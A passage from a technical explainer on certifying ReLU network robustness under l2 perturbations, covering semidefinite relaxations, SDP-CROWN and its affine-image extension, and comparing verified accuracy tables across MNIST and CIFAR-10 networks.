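A Lipschitz bound accounts for Euclidean length but doesn't use information about which neurons are active near a given image. Bound propagation uses that local information but doesn't preserve the shape of the ball. Semidefinite relaxations keep both the shape and the local information, but they require too much computation for large networks. SDP-CROWN, from 2025, uses the one part of these relaxations that is fast to compute.

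### Products as matrix entries

Take one layer of ReLUs whose preactivation vector z lies in an ℓ2 ball with centre ẑ and radius ρ. Split each preactivation into a positive part u = max(z, 0) and a negative part v = max(−z, 0). Then

z = u − v, ReLU(z) = u, u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0, uv = 0

Only the last condition is nonconvex. The relaxation removes it in three steps:

1. Add variables U and V to stand for the squares u² and v².
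2. Put everything in a matrix with the rows (1, u, v), (u, U, 0) and (v, 0, V), where the zeros stand for the product uv. If U and V really are the squares, this matrix has rank 1 and is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue.
3. Drop the rank condition and keep the rest. The remaining problem is convex.

The ball now takes a single linear inequality. Expanding ‖z − ẑ‖₂² and using uᵢvᵢ = 0 gives

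(U₁ + V₁) + … + (Uₙ + Vₙ) − 2ẑ·(u − v) + ‖ẑ‖₂² ≤ ρ²

For a ball centered at the origin, the constraint caps the sum of the diagonal matrix entries that hold the squared coordinates. A box needs a separate inequality for each coordinate. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) writes this inequality as x² − (a + b)x + ab ≤ 0 for a coordinate x between a and b.

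We can picture the relaxation as replacing each preactivation with a random variable. Then u and v are the averages of its positive and negative parts, and U and V are the averages of their squares. If a preactivation is 1 or −1 with equal probability, it averages 0, but the neuron's average output is 0.5. The average square of the preactivation is 1, which is the most a unit ball allows for all neurons combined. If two neurons split that total equally, their average outputs reach only 0.354 each, or 0.707 together. This matches the limit given earlier for the tightest convex relaxation, while the triangle relaxation allows 1.

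The same reasoning shows that the relaxation is exact for the earlier example f(x) = −(ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(xₙ)) over the unit ball, where CROWN's bound was far too low. Each uᵢ² is at most Uᵢ, so the squares of the outputs sum to at most 1. The outputs therefore sum to at most √n, which gives a lower bound of −√n on f, equal to its true minimum.

*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced a relaxation of this kind for ReLU networks of any depth. It gave useful guarantees on three networks that were not trained with it in mind. For a whole network, the matrix has a row and a column for every input and neuron, and each entry stands for the product of two of their values, which can come from different layers.

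That matrix is why the method takes so much time and memory. With n neurons it has about n² entries, and a solver has to keep it positive semidefinite at every step, usually by factorising it, which takes about n³ operations. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the work by eight. For general-purpose solvers, the work can grow as n⁶ in the worst case. According to Chiu and Zhang, an MNIST classifier with a single layer of 200 ReLUs needs a matrix with about a million entries, close to the limit of such solvers. For a network with 65,546 neurons, storing the matrix in double precision would take 34 gigabytes.

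### When dropping the rank condition costs nothing

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the relaxed answer is the true one. Zhang treats the matrix as a table of inner products between vectors, with one vector for each number in the problem. The constant 1 becomes a unit vector e. A number x becomes a vector whose component along e is x and whose squared length is the matrix entry that stands for x². If all the vectors lie along e, they behave like ordinary numbers, and the solution is valid for the original problem. If a vector has a component perpendicular to e, the entry that stands for x² is larger than x².

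The theorems concern a modified attack problem, which is to find the smallest change to the input that brings the network's output within a distance r of a chosen target. For a single ReLU with starting input −1 and target output 1, the relaxation is exact if r is below 0.5 or at least 1, and loose in between. At r = 0.8, the nearest input that meets this condition is 0.2, at a distance of 1.2, but the relaxation gives a lower bound of only 1.04.

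For one hidden layer, Zhang proves that the relaxation is exact when r is small enough, under conditions on the weights and the target. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) adds conditions for ellipsoidal and rectangular input sets. With several layers, the relaxation is usually loose. Even applying a second ReLU directly after the first can make it looser, although the output stays the same because ReLU(ReLU(x)) = ReLU(x). In the one-layer problem, the relaxed output must lie inside a sphere around the target. In the two-layer problem, the corresponding region for the first ReLU's output has a hyperbolic boundary, where the best choice can be a sideways vector.

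In Zhang's experiments on a convolutional MNIST network, the relaxation was exact in up to 100% of 1,000 instances when the problem used only the first layer, and in none when it used two or more layers. Each instance took 15 to 60 minutes.

Misclassification is the limiting case of this problem as r goes to infinity, and the relaxation is generally loose there too. A loose relaxation can still give a proof, because any positive lower bound is enough.

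### A low-rank solver

In 2023 Chiu and Zhang made the relaxation practical for small networks by writing its matrix as the product of a tall, thin matrix and its own transpose, so they never form the full matrix. Any such product is positive semidefinite. The thin matrix has one row per neuron and r columns. With r = 10, the 200-ReLU classifier needs about 10,000 numbers instead of nearly half a million.

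With r = 1 this is the original verification problem, and with r = n + 1 it is the full semidefinite relaxation. Intermediate values of r give intermediate bounds. However, the problem is no longer convex, so an optimiser may stop at a point that isn't the minimum. The value there would be too high, and a verifier that used it as a bound could "prove" something false.

Chiu and Zhang avoid this with a bound that holds for any set of multipliers with the right signs, however the optimiser found them:

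margin ≥ z₀ + R² · min(0, λₘᵢₙ)

Here z₀ is one of the multipliers, λₘᵢₙ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from all of them, and R² is a cap on the sum of the relaxation's diagonal entries. The method then runs as follows:

1. Start with two columns, from the point that a PGD attack finds, and run a standard nonlinear optimiser.
2. Compute λₘᵢₙ from the optimiser's multipliers. If it is close enough to zero, accept the bound.
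3. If it is clearly negative, the corresponding eigenvector shows how to lower the objective by adding a column. Add it and return to step 1.

Ten columns were always enough in their experiments, although a guarantee in theory can require a number on the order of √n.

A version called BM-Full also gives the solver a range for every hidden neuron, computed by linear programming. These ranges matter in deep networks. On a network with nine hidden layers, BM-Full's bound was tighter than that of the best linear relaxation, but without the ranges the bound was looser, in line with Zhang's analysis.

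Chiu and Zhang tested the method under both norms on networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. This table shows how many of the first 1,000 correctly classified MNIST images each method proved robust. LP-Full solves the triangle relaxation with the tightest ranges that linear programming can give:

| Training, norm and radius | PGD upper bound | BM-Full | α,β-CROWN | LP-Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
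| Adversarial, ℓ2, 1.0 | 774 | 762 | 672 | 209 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 831 | 791 | 791 | 314 |
| Ordinary, ℓ2, 0.5 | 732 | 696 | 424 | 232 |
| Ordinary, ℓ∞, 0.03 | 775 | 729 | 713 | 278 |

Under ℓ∞, branch and bound nearly matched the semidefinite method and was much faster, taking 2 and 16 seconds per image on the two networks, compared with 87 and 143. Under ℓ2 it did much worse than the semidefinite method, especially on the ordinary network, where it was also slower (159 seconds compared with 127). The semidefinite relaxation therefore helps much more under ℓ2, at least on networks small enough for it.

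### SDP-CROWN's linear bound

Bound propagation only needs a linear function below each layer's weighted ReLUs, so a verifier doesn't have to keep the whole matrix if the relaxation can supply that function. In the SDP-CROWN paper, Chiu and colleagues apply the relaxation to one layer at a time, which is also the setting in which it can be exact. Their theorem states that for every z in the ball with centre ẑ and radius ρ,

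c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h(g, λ)

where

h(g, λ) = −½ [λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ]

φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0)

The inequality holds for any slopes g and any λ > 0. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes that α-CROWN tunes for the box and replaces only the constant. It therefore adds one number, λ, per layer, while the full relaxation would add about n² for a layer of n neurons.

Chiu and colleagues prove the theorem by taking the dual of the semidefinite relaxation. It splits into small blocks, one set per neuron, and every multiplier except λ has a best value that they can write down. A more direct calculation leads to the same formula:

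1. For given slopes g, the best constant is the minimum of c·ReLU(z) − g·z over the ball.
2. Inside the ball, ‖z − ẑ‖₂² − ρ² is never positive. Adding λ/2 times this quantity can only lower the objective, so the minimum of the new function over all z, with no constraint, is a valid constant.
3. The squared distance is a sum over neurons, so the new function is too, and we can minimise it one neuron at a time.
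4. If zᵢ is a positive number t, its term is λt²/2 + (cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ)t, plus a constant λẑᵢ²/2. If zᵢ is −t, its term is λt²/2 + (gᵢ + λẑᵢ)t, plus the same constant.
5. The minimum of λt²/2 + at over t ≥ 0 is −min(a, 0)²/(2λ). The lower of the two cases is therefore −φᵢ²/(2λ), and adding up all the terms gives h.

One parameter is enough because the neurons interact only through the total squared distance (Step 3), and λ is the multiplier for that total.

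For a ball centred at zero, the best λ has a formula. The constant becomes −½(λρ² + ‖φ‖₂²/λ), which is largest at λ = ‖φ‖₂/ρ, where it equals −ρ‖φ‖₂. With α-CROWN's slopes, gᵢ is cᵢ/2 where cᵢ is negative and αᵢcᵢ where it is positive, so φ consists of the negative entries of g. This gives the change of norm described earlier:

−ρ‖min(g, 0)‖₁ becomes −ρ‖min(g, 0)‖₂

For example, let c = (−6, −8) and ρ = 1. The slopes are (−3, −4), so the constant rises from −7 to −5. The linear part has a minimum of −5 over the ball, so the lower bound is −10 instead of −12. The true minimum is also −10, at z = (0.6, 0.8). Chiu and colleagues prove that no larger constant is valid for a zero-centred ball, whatever the slopes.

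Away from zero there is no such guarantee, and the new constant can be slightly worse than the old one. For example, a single neuron with c = −1, ẑ = 0.5 and ρ = 1 has z between −0.5 and 1.5. CROWN's slope is −0.75 and its constant is −0.375, but the best λ for that slope gives a constant of −0.4375. This can happen because the relaxation limits only the average squared distance from the centre, so some of the random points it averages over can lie outside the ball.

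An extension in the paper's appendix adds each neuron's interval to the problem, with another multiplier per neuron, and recovers −0.375 in this example. The basic formula already improved on α-CROWN in Chiu and colleagues' tests on three networks. SDP-CROWN's constants, averaged over all layers and 90 margin problems, were higher than α-CROWN's at every radius they tested.

### Carrying the ball to later layers

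The theorem needs a ball around each layer's preactivations. SDP-CROWN gets it from the Lipschitz argument behind LipNaive. The centre is the layer's preactivation vector at the reference input, and the radius for layer k is

‖W⁽ᵏ⁾‖₂ · … · ‖W⁽¹⁾‖₂ · ρ

The paper's formula for the centre multiplies x̂ by the weight matrices but leaves out the ReLUs between them. The argument works only if the ball is centred on the network's actual values, because a ball around any other point might not contain every reachable preactivation.

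The rest of the method is CROWN's backward pass, with a different constant at each ReLU layer. At the input, the dual norm gives the minimum over the original ball, as before. Gradient ascent adjusts α and λ together for 300 steps.

The small network with output −|x₁ − x₂| shows the benefit of the combination. The product of spectral norms places its two second-layer preactivations in a ball of radius 2 around zero. SDP-CROWN uses this ball to compute the constant −2 × 0.707 = −1.414, with slopes of −½ for both neurons. When the backward pass substitutes the layer below, the two linear terms cancel because one preactivation is minus the other. The final bound is −1.414, while LipNaive gives −2.83. SDP-CROWN's bound equals the true minimum even though the ball is far larger than the set of reachable preactivations, which is only a line segment inside it.

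A ball fits a layer's output badly when the layer stretches some directions more than others. Chiu and colleagues give the example of a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5). It turns the unit ball into a tilted ellipse with half-axes of about 1.62 and 0.62, and the smallest ball containing that ellipse has 2.6 times its area. Their appendix extends the theorem to axis-aligned ellipsoids and their intersections with boxes, but neither shape can be tilted to match the ellipse.

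### The 2025 experiment

Chiu and colleagues compared the methods on nine networks, using the first 200 test images for each. They took the architectures from earlier work but retrained every network to have a small Lipschitz constant. First they trained a network in the usual way. Then they trained a new copy from scratch to imitate its outputs, with a penalty on the spectral norms. The table gives accuracy on clean images and verified accuracy, in per cent:

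| Network and ℓ2 radius | Clean | PGD upper bound | SDP-CROWN | LipNaive | BICCOS | β-CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 79 | 54 | 32.5 | 29 | 38 | 36 | 1.5 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, 0.3 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.5 | 77.5 | 17 | 16 | 0 |
| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 89.5 | 84 | 79.5 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, 24/255 | 62 | 55.5 | 49 | 39 | 20 | 20 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B, 24/255 | 66 | 59.5 | 49.5 | 33 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
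| CIFAR-10 CNN-C, 24/255 | 51 | 47 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 36 | 35.5 | 24.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, 24/255 | 60.5 | 52.5 | 43.5 | 33 | 18 | 17.5 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep, 24/255 | 53 | 50.5 | 46 | 39.5 | 31.5 | 30.5 | 22.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 74 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 6 | 5 | 2.5 |

The CIFAR-10 ConvLarge network has about 65,000 neurons, counting its inputs and outputs. On this network, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image and α-CROWN took 47. β-CROWN and BICCOS each took more than 280 seconds, with a limit of 300. Across the nine networks, SDP-CROWN never took much more than three times as long as α-CROWN.

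The large gap between SDP-CROWN and α-CROWN supports the diagnosis that bound propagation loses the shape of the ball at the ReLUs. Results from a linear programming verifier that solved the triangle relaxation with the exact ball as its input set also support it. The verifier finished on only three of the networks. On CNN-C it proved 24.5%, the same as α-CROWN, so a better solution of the same relaxation gained nothing there.

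LipNaive is the more demanding baseline, because it uses the same spectral norms and takes almost no computation. SDP-CROWN outperformed it by 2.5 to 4 percentage points on the MNIST networks and by 6 to 16.5 points on the CIFAR-10 networks. On ConvLarge, SDP-CROWN closed 16 points of the 25-point gap between LipNaive and the PGD upper bound.

The MNIST MLP, with 200 ReLUs, is the exception. BM-Full proved 53% of the images robust, nearly all of those for which the attack found no adversarial example, while SDP-CROWN proved 32.5%. BM-Full took 0.3 hours per image and SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds. The branch-and-bound tools also did better than SDP-CROWN, because a network this small has relatively few neurons to split. The best of them, GCP-CROWN, proved 41%.

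Chiu and colleagues write in their abstract that SDP-CROWN's tightness "approaches that of costly SDP-based methods". They could run such a method only on the MLP, where the difference was 20.5 points. On the larger networks, the evidence that SDP-CROWN is nearly tight comes from the PGD bound, and it is good for some of them, such as the MNIST ConvSmall.

### What the retraining implies

Chiu and colleagues retrained the networks to have small Lipschitz constants so that the verifiers could be compared. If an attack succeeds on nearly every image at a given radius, or no scalable method can prove any image robust, the results are little help in judging which verifier is better. On the retrained networks, most of the correctly classified images withstood the attack, and the methods' scores differed more widely.

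But the retraining helps some methods more than others. It directly reduces the spectral norms, which determine LipNaive's bound and the size of SDP-CROWN's balls. Six weight matrices come before the last ReLU layer of ConvLarge. If each has spectral norm 1, the ball at that layer keeps the original radius of 8/255, or about 0.03. If each has norm 3, the radius is 729 times larger, about 23, and the ball is unlikely to rule out any points that matter. α-CROWN and the tools built on it don't use spectral norms, so they gain only indirectly.

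The adversarially trained network from the 2023 experiment makes a useful comparison, because it has the same layout as the MNIST MLP and faced the same ℓ2 radius of 1.0:

| | Adversarially trained (2023) | Retrained for a small Lipschitz constant (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 96.7% | 79% |
| Verified accuracy, BM-Full | about 74% | 53% |
| Share of PGD upper bound proved by branch and bound | 87% | 67% |

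The differences are large enough to matter, though small ones would not be, because the last row uses α,β-CROWN for 2023 and β-CROWN for 2025, and the papers used different numbers of images and different hardware. The retrained network was less accurate, less robust and harder to verify with branch and bound. Its advantage was that a product of spectral norms, computed in a fraction of a second, could prove 29% of images robust.

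The theorem requires only a ball that fits, not a small Lipschitz constant. The 2025 paper has no SDP-CROWN results for networks with standard or adversarial training. Chiu and colleagues added both kinds of network when they reran these benchmarks in November 2026.

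## What happens on networks without small Lipschitz constants?

Most trained networks have large Lipschitz constants because they were trained without any constraint to keep them small. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* gives three reasons for verifying such networks as they are. Developers can use any training method that makes a network robust in practice, even if the result is hard to verify. Companies can't easily change their training pipelines. And if a learned generator defines the perturbations, the verifier has to bound the generator too, even when the classifier was trained to be easy to verify.

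The product of spectral norms is 0.99 for CNN-A, one of the CIFAR-10 networks from the 2025 experiment. It is 632 for CNN-A-Adv, which has the same layers but was trained on adversarial examples without that penalty. At an ℓ2 radius of 32/255, a product of 632 allows the vector of scores to move by up to 79, and LipNaive can't prove any image robust. SDP-CROWN also relies on spectral norms and verified only 9% of images on this network, although 63.5% withstood a PGD attack.

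### Geometric loss

In their November 2026 paper, Chiu and colleagues trace the problem to two kinds of error. Geometric loss comes from enclosing the possible preactivations in too large a shape, and functional loss comes from using only some of the linear bounds that hold over that shape. α-CROWN has no functional loss within a layer, because its lines are optimal for a box. Its weakness under ℓ2 is the geometric loss from using a box to enclose the preactivations.

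SDP-CROWN replaces the box with a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid, but a weight matrix usually tilts a ball as well as stretching it. Take two inputs in the unit ball around the origin and two neurons with preactivations

z₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and z₂ = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂

The possible pairs (z₁, z₂) fill the tilted ellipse from the previous section, with half-axes of 1.62 and 0.62. SDP-CROWN can enclose it in an axis-aligned ellipse as follows:

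1. Find how far each preactivation can reach. By the dual norm, this is the length of its weight vector, 0.707 for z₁ and 1.581 for z₂.
2. Take these lengths as provisional half-axes. The resulting ellipse is too small, because the tilted one sticks out of it.
3. Enlarge it by the smallest factor that makes it contain the tilted ellipse. The factor here is 1.203, so the half-axes become 0.851 and 1.902.

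The result is 15% too wide along the tilted ellipse's long axis and 51% too wide along its short axis. (The 2025 paper by Chiu and colleagues illustrates the same matrix with half-axes of 0.546 and 1.936, but z₁ can reach 0.707, so that ellipse would miss part of the set.)

The waste is much greater when two neurons have similar weights. With weight vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the true ellipse has half-axes of 1.414 and 0.141. The axis-aligned enclosure is a circle of radius 1.414, ten times too wide in the narrow direction.

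This problem is even worse in convolutional networks. The first layer of the MNIST networks in the November experiment turns 784 pixels into 3,136 preactivations. The image of a 784-dimensional ball is therefore flat in at least 2,352 orthogonal directions, while an axis-aligned ellipsoid around it has some thickness in every direction. The retrained networks have flat directions too, but their small spectral norms keep the ellipsoid small enough to be useful.

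### Functional loss

SDP-CROWN takes the slopes of its linear bounds from α-CROWN, which computes them for a box. These slopes are optimal for a ball centred at zero but can be poor for a ball centred elsewhere.

Suppose that 100 preactivations fill an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 centred at −0.05 in every coordinate, and that the output is minus the sum of their ReLUs. The output's true minimum is −5, reached when every preactivation is 0.05. Each preactivation ranges from −1.05 to 0.95, so α-CROWN's upper line for each ReLU has slope 0.475, and the linear lower bound on the output has slope −0.475 in every preactivation.

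On the far side of the ball, every preactivation is −0.15 and the output is 0. The sloping part of the bound equals 7.125 there, so the constant can't be higher than −7.125. The bound holds with that constant, but at the true minimum, where the sloping part is −2.375, it is −9.5. Tuning α doesn't help here either.

With slopes of zero, the constant can be −5, which makes the bound exact. A verifier that can adjust the slopes can find this bound. α-CROWN's bound for this ball is −52.25, so SDP-CROWN had already removed most of the error.

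### Keeping the image of the previous set

Affine-image SDP-CROWN addresses both losses. Consider one layer with weights W and biases b, whose inputs lie in an ellipsoid with centre x̂. The method goes through six steps:

1. Find an interval for each preactivation from the bounds on the earlier layers, as α-CROWN does.
2. Describe the preactivations in three ways at once: by the box of intervals, by an axis-aligned ellipsoid, and by the affine image, which is the set of all points Wx + b with x in the input ellipsoid. The bound only has to hold where all three overlap.
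3. Choose any slopes g for the linear bound, and a positive weight λⱼ for each neuron.
4. Compute a constant h for which g·z + h is a valid lower bound on the layer's weighted ReLUs.
5. Substitute Wx + b for z and continue with the layer below. At the input, the dual norm gives the minimum, as in CROWN.
6. Adjust the slopes and weights by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN does with α.

At the first layer, the affine image is exactly the set of possible preactivations. At later layers, the method still applies the weight matrix exactly, but any error in the description of the layer's inputs carries over to the preactivations.

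If we use only the affine image, the constant is

h = −½ [σ + Σⱼ (φⱼ²/λⱼ − λⱼẑⱼ²)]

φⱼ = min(cⱼ − gⱼ − λⱼẑⱼ, gⱼ + λⱼẑⱼ, 0)

where ẑ = Wx̂ + b, and σ is a number that the weighted squared distance

λ₁(z₁ − ẑ₁)² + … + λₘ(zₘ − ẑₘ)²

never exceeds on the affine image. The derivation is the same as for SDP-CROWN, whose formula follows if every neuron has the same weight λ and σ = λρ². The full theorem has further multipliers for the box and the axis-aligned ellipsoid.

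Separate weights make it possible to fit a tilted set. In the two-neuron example, let the output be −(ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)) and the slopes −½ each. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 1/3, the cross terms cancel:

z₁² + z₂²/3 = x₁² + x₂²/3

This is at most 1 on the unit ball, so σ = 1 and h = −1. The sloping part of the bound is −x₁, which can also fall to −1. The table compares the result with what the same slopes give over other shapes:

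| Shape that the bound has to cover | Best constant | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Box | −1.144 | −2.144 |
| Axis-aligned ellipse | −1.042 | −2.042 |
| Overlap of box and axis-aligned ellipse | −1.027 | −2.027 |
| Tilted ellipse | −1 | −2 |

The true minimum is −2, at x = (1, 0), so the bound over the tilted ellipse is exact.

### The row-sum test

The expensive part is finding σ. Write each input as x = x̂ + Du, where the diagonal matrix D holds the ellipsoid's half-axes and u has length at most 1. The weighted squared distance is then uᵀMu, with

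M = D Wᵀ diag(λ) W D

The smallest valid σ is the largest eigenvalue of M, a matrix with one row for each input to the layer. M depends on the weights λ, so an exact method would have to find a new eigenvalue at every step where λ changes. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* uses repeated forward and backward passes through the network to do this for a similar condition. SDP-CROWN instead multiplies the largest λⱼ by the square of a spectral norm, which takes little compute but discards information about the directions in W.

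Affine-image SDP-CROWN uses a bound based on Gershgorin's circle theorem. For any positive scalings l₁, …, lₙ, the largest eigenvalue of M is at most the largest of the row values

Mᵢᵢ + Σ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|, summed over all j ≠ i

For example, if three neurons have weight vectors (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), every λⱼ is 1, and the inputs fill the unit ball, then M has rows (5, 2) and (2, 2), and its largest eigenvalue is 6.

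| Scalings (l₁, l₂) | Value of row 1 | Value of row 2 | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5 + 2 = 7 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 7 |
| (2, 1) | 5 + ½·2 = 6 | 2 + 2·2 = 6 | 6 |

The test overestimates the eigenvalue by a sixth without scaling, but is exact with the right scaling. Gradient ascent can search for that scaling while optimizing the other variables.

For a 2×2 matrix, some scaling always gives the exact value. With three or more inputs this can fail, because the test ignores the signs of the entries. For example, the 3×3 matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere has a largest eigenvalue of 3, but no scaling brings the test's bound below 4.

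Designers of Lipschitz networks had already used these row sums. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) divides each column of a weight matrix by the square root of a row sum of |WᵀW|, which guarantees a spectral norm of at most 1. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, added scalings that the network learns during training and pointed out that the row-sum condition can be much stricter than the full matrix condition. This strictness limits which functions a layer can compute when the condition is built into the network's design, but in a verifier it only loosens the bound.

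### Other input norms

An appendix to the November paper extends the theorem to inputs in any ℓp ball with p ≥ 1. The row values stay the same, but the method combines them in a way that depends on p. For ℓ2 it takes the largest, and for ℓ∞ it adds them up, because each uᵢ² can then reach 1 independently. For p between 2 and ∞, it takes their ℓq norm, where 2/p + 1/q = 1. For p below 2, it uses the ℓ2 rule.

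The best scaling depends on the norm. For the matrix with rows (5, 2) and (2, 2), the scaling (2, 1) gives an exact bound over the ball but a bound of 12 over the box. Without scaling, the bound over the box is 7 + 4 = 11, which is the true maximum.

The extension could also help with ℓ∞. In the earlier example where a 45-degree rotation turned an ℓ∞ box into a diamond, the true minimum was −1.414 and CROWN's bound was −2.121. The affine-image formula gives a tighter bound of −1.707. Chiu and colleagues report experiments only with ℓ2.

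### Convolutions and branch and bound

With convolutions, the row-sum test takes little computation because most entries of M are zero. Two inputs interact only if some window of the convolution covers both. With a 4×4 kernel, they can be at most three pixels apart in each direction, so each input interacts with at most 7×7 positions. A row of M then has at most 49 non-zero entries out of 784 for an MNIST image, and at most 147 out of 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 colour image. The software computes only those entries, in parallel on a graphics processor. Having few non-zero entries off the diagonal also tends to make the test tighter.

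A fully connected layer has no such structure. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the fully connected layer after the convolutions has 2,048 inputs, so M would have about 4.2 million entries, nearly all non-zero.

Chiu and colleagues add branch and bound by keeping the search procedure of α,β-CROWN and replacing the bound it computes for each case. Each split on a ReLU adds a β multiplier, as in β-CROWN. They tune the weights λ and the scalings l once, before any splitting, and then keep them fixed, so they compute σ only once. The bounds remain valid, but they might be tighter if λ and l were tuned again for each case.

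### Results without Lipschitz regularisation

Chiu and colleagues tested the method on five networks from earlier papers. All have two convolutional and two fully connected layers. "NOR" marks normal training and "Adv" adversarial training. The branch-and-bound tools had 150 seconds per instance, and the original SDP-CROWN ran with its interval extension, the stronger of its two versions. The table gives verified accuracy in per cent:

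| Network and ℓ2 radius | Product of spectral norms | PGD upper bound | Affine-image with branch and bound | Affine-image alone | SDP-CROWN | BICCOS | β-CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 1,132 | 98 | 86.5 | 69 | 42 | 30.5 | 29.5 | 3 |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 514 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.5 | 33 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 325 | 75.5 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 34.5 | 25 | 24 | 5 |
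| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 632 | 63.5 | 49 | 39.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 446 | 53 | 42 | 37.5 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 0.5 |

LipNaive verified 0% on all five networks. Even without splitting, the new method beat the best earlier result on each by 17 to 57.5 percentage points. These differences are far too large to come from the choice of test images.

The method is also reasonably fast. On CNN-A-Adv, it took 25 seconds per image on its own and 49 with branch and bound, while β-CROWN took 122 seconds and verified about a quarter as many images. SDP-CROWN took 8 seconds but verified fewer images than β-CROWN.

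The MNIST results weaken the case for retraining a network just to verify it. CNN-small ADV, an ordinary adversarially trained network, has the same layers as the retrained MNIST ConvSmall but classifies 98.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 87.5% for the retrained network. The new method verified 96.5% on CNN-small ADV at radius 0.25, while the best result on the retrained network was 84.5% at the slightly larger radius of 0.3.

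### The retrained networks again

Chiu and colleagues also reran the nine networks from 2025, at the same radii. α-CROWN and LipNaive scored exactly as before. The other results, again in per cent, were:

| Network and ℓ2 radius | PGD upper bound | Affine-image with branch and bound | Affine-image alone | SDP-CROWN | BICCOS | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 44 | 32.5 | 40.5 | 39 |
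| MNIST ConvSmall, 0.3 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84 | 81.5 | 17 | 16.5 |
| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 84 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.5 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, 24/255 | 55.5 | 54 | 51.5 | 49 | 20 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B, 24/255 | 59.5 | 58 | 52.5 | 49.5 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C, 24/255 | 47 | 45.5 | 45 | 42.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, 24/255 | 52.5 | 51 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep, 24/255 | 50 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 45.5 | 31.5 | 30.5 |
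| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 66.5 | 63.5 | 6 | 6 |

With branch and bound, the new method came within two points of the PGD bound on every network. On MNIST ConvSmall it reached the bound, so no image remained undecided.

Despite the method's name, the affine image seems not to have contributed to these nine results. Chiu and colleagues describe adding that constraint only on the five networks without Lipschitz regularisation. On the retrained networks they used the same balls as SDP-CROWN, which were already nearly tight. The improvement of 2 to 11.5 points without splitting therefore comes mainly from freeing the slopes, and roughly measures SDP-CROWN's functional loss.

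The PGD bound for the MLP conflicts with the 2025 experiment, in which the semidefinite method BM-Full was reported to prove 53% of images robust at this radius. The new attack failed on only 50.5%. If both experiments used the same network and the same 200 images, at least five images were reported as proved robust but broken by the attack. The November paper doesn't mention the conflict. The two experiments may have treated the valid pixel range differently, or one of them may contain an error. Until this is resolved, the 53% figure is a doubtful benchmark for faster methods.

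### Which change helps most?

To separate the effects, Chiu and colleagues compared five versions of the bound over a range of radii, averaging each over 20 images and all nine wrong classes. On networks without Lipschitz regularisation, the versions ranked as follows, from loosest to tightest:

1. α-CROWN
2. the original SDP-CROWN
3. SDP-CROWN with free slopes
4. the affine image with all scalings fixed at 1
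5. the affine image with tuned scalings

The differences grew with the radius. On the retrained networks, the last three versions were almost identical, which we would expect if the balls are nearly tight there. The ablation measures average margins, not verified accuracy, so we can't tell from it how many of the 30.5 points gained on CNN-A-Adv came from each change.

### Size, depth and radius

The five networks without Lipschitz regularisation are small. The largest have about 9,300 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, just below the 10,000 at which Chiu and colleagues consider full semidefinite methods too computationally demanding. The evidence that the new method scales further comes from the retrained ConvLarge, which has about 65,000 neurons, but the experiment didn't use the affine-image constraint on that network. The experiment also didn't run a full semidefinite method on the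 five networks, so it doesn't show how much tightness is lost by using the row-sum test.

On those five networks, the affine-image constraint applied only to the first layer. That layer contains about two thirds of the ReLUs in the CIFAR-10 networks, but the deeper layers still lose the tilt of the set. The amount of computation is a likely reason for this limit, since M could have about 3.2 million non-zero entries in the second convolutional layer of these networks, seven times as many as in the first. So far the method handles only ReLU activations, and each affine image uses the weights of a single layer. Chiu and colleagues leave tighter shapes that combine several layers to future work.

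The radii are small as well. An ℓ2 change of 32/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by just over half a brightness level out of 256. Even at these radii, neither the attack nor the verifier succeeds on between 11 and 14.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so those images remain undecided.

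## How can results under the two norms be compared?

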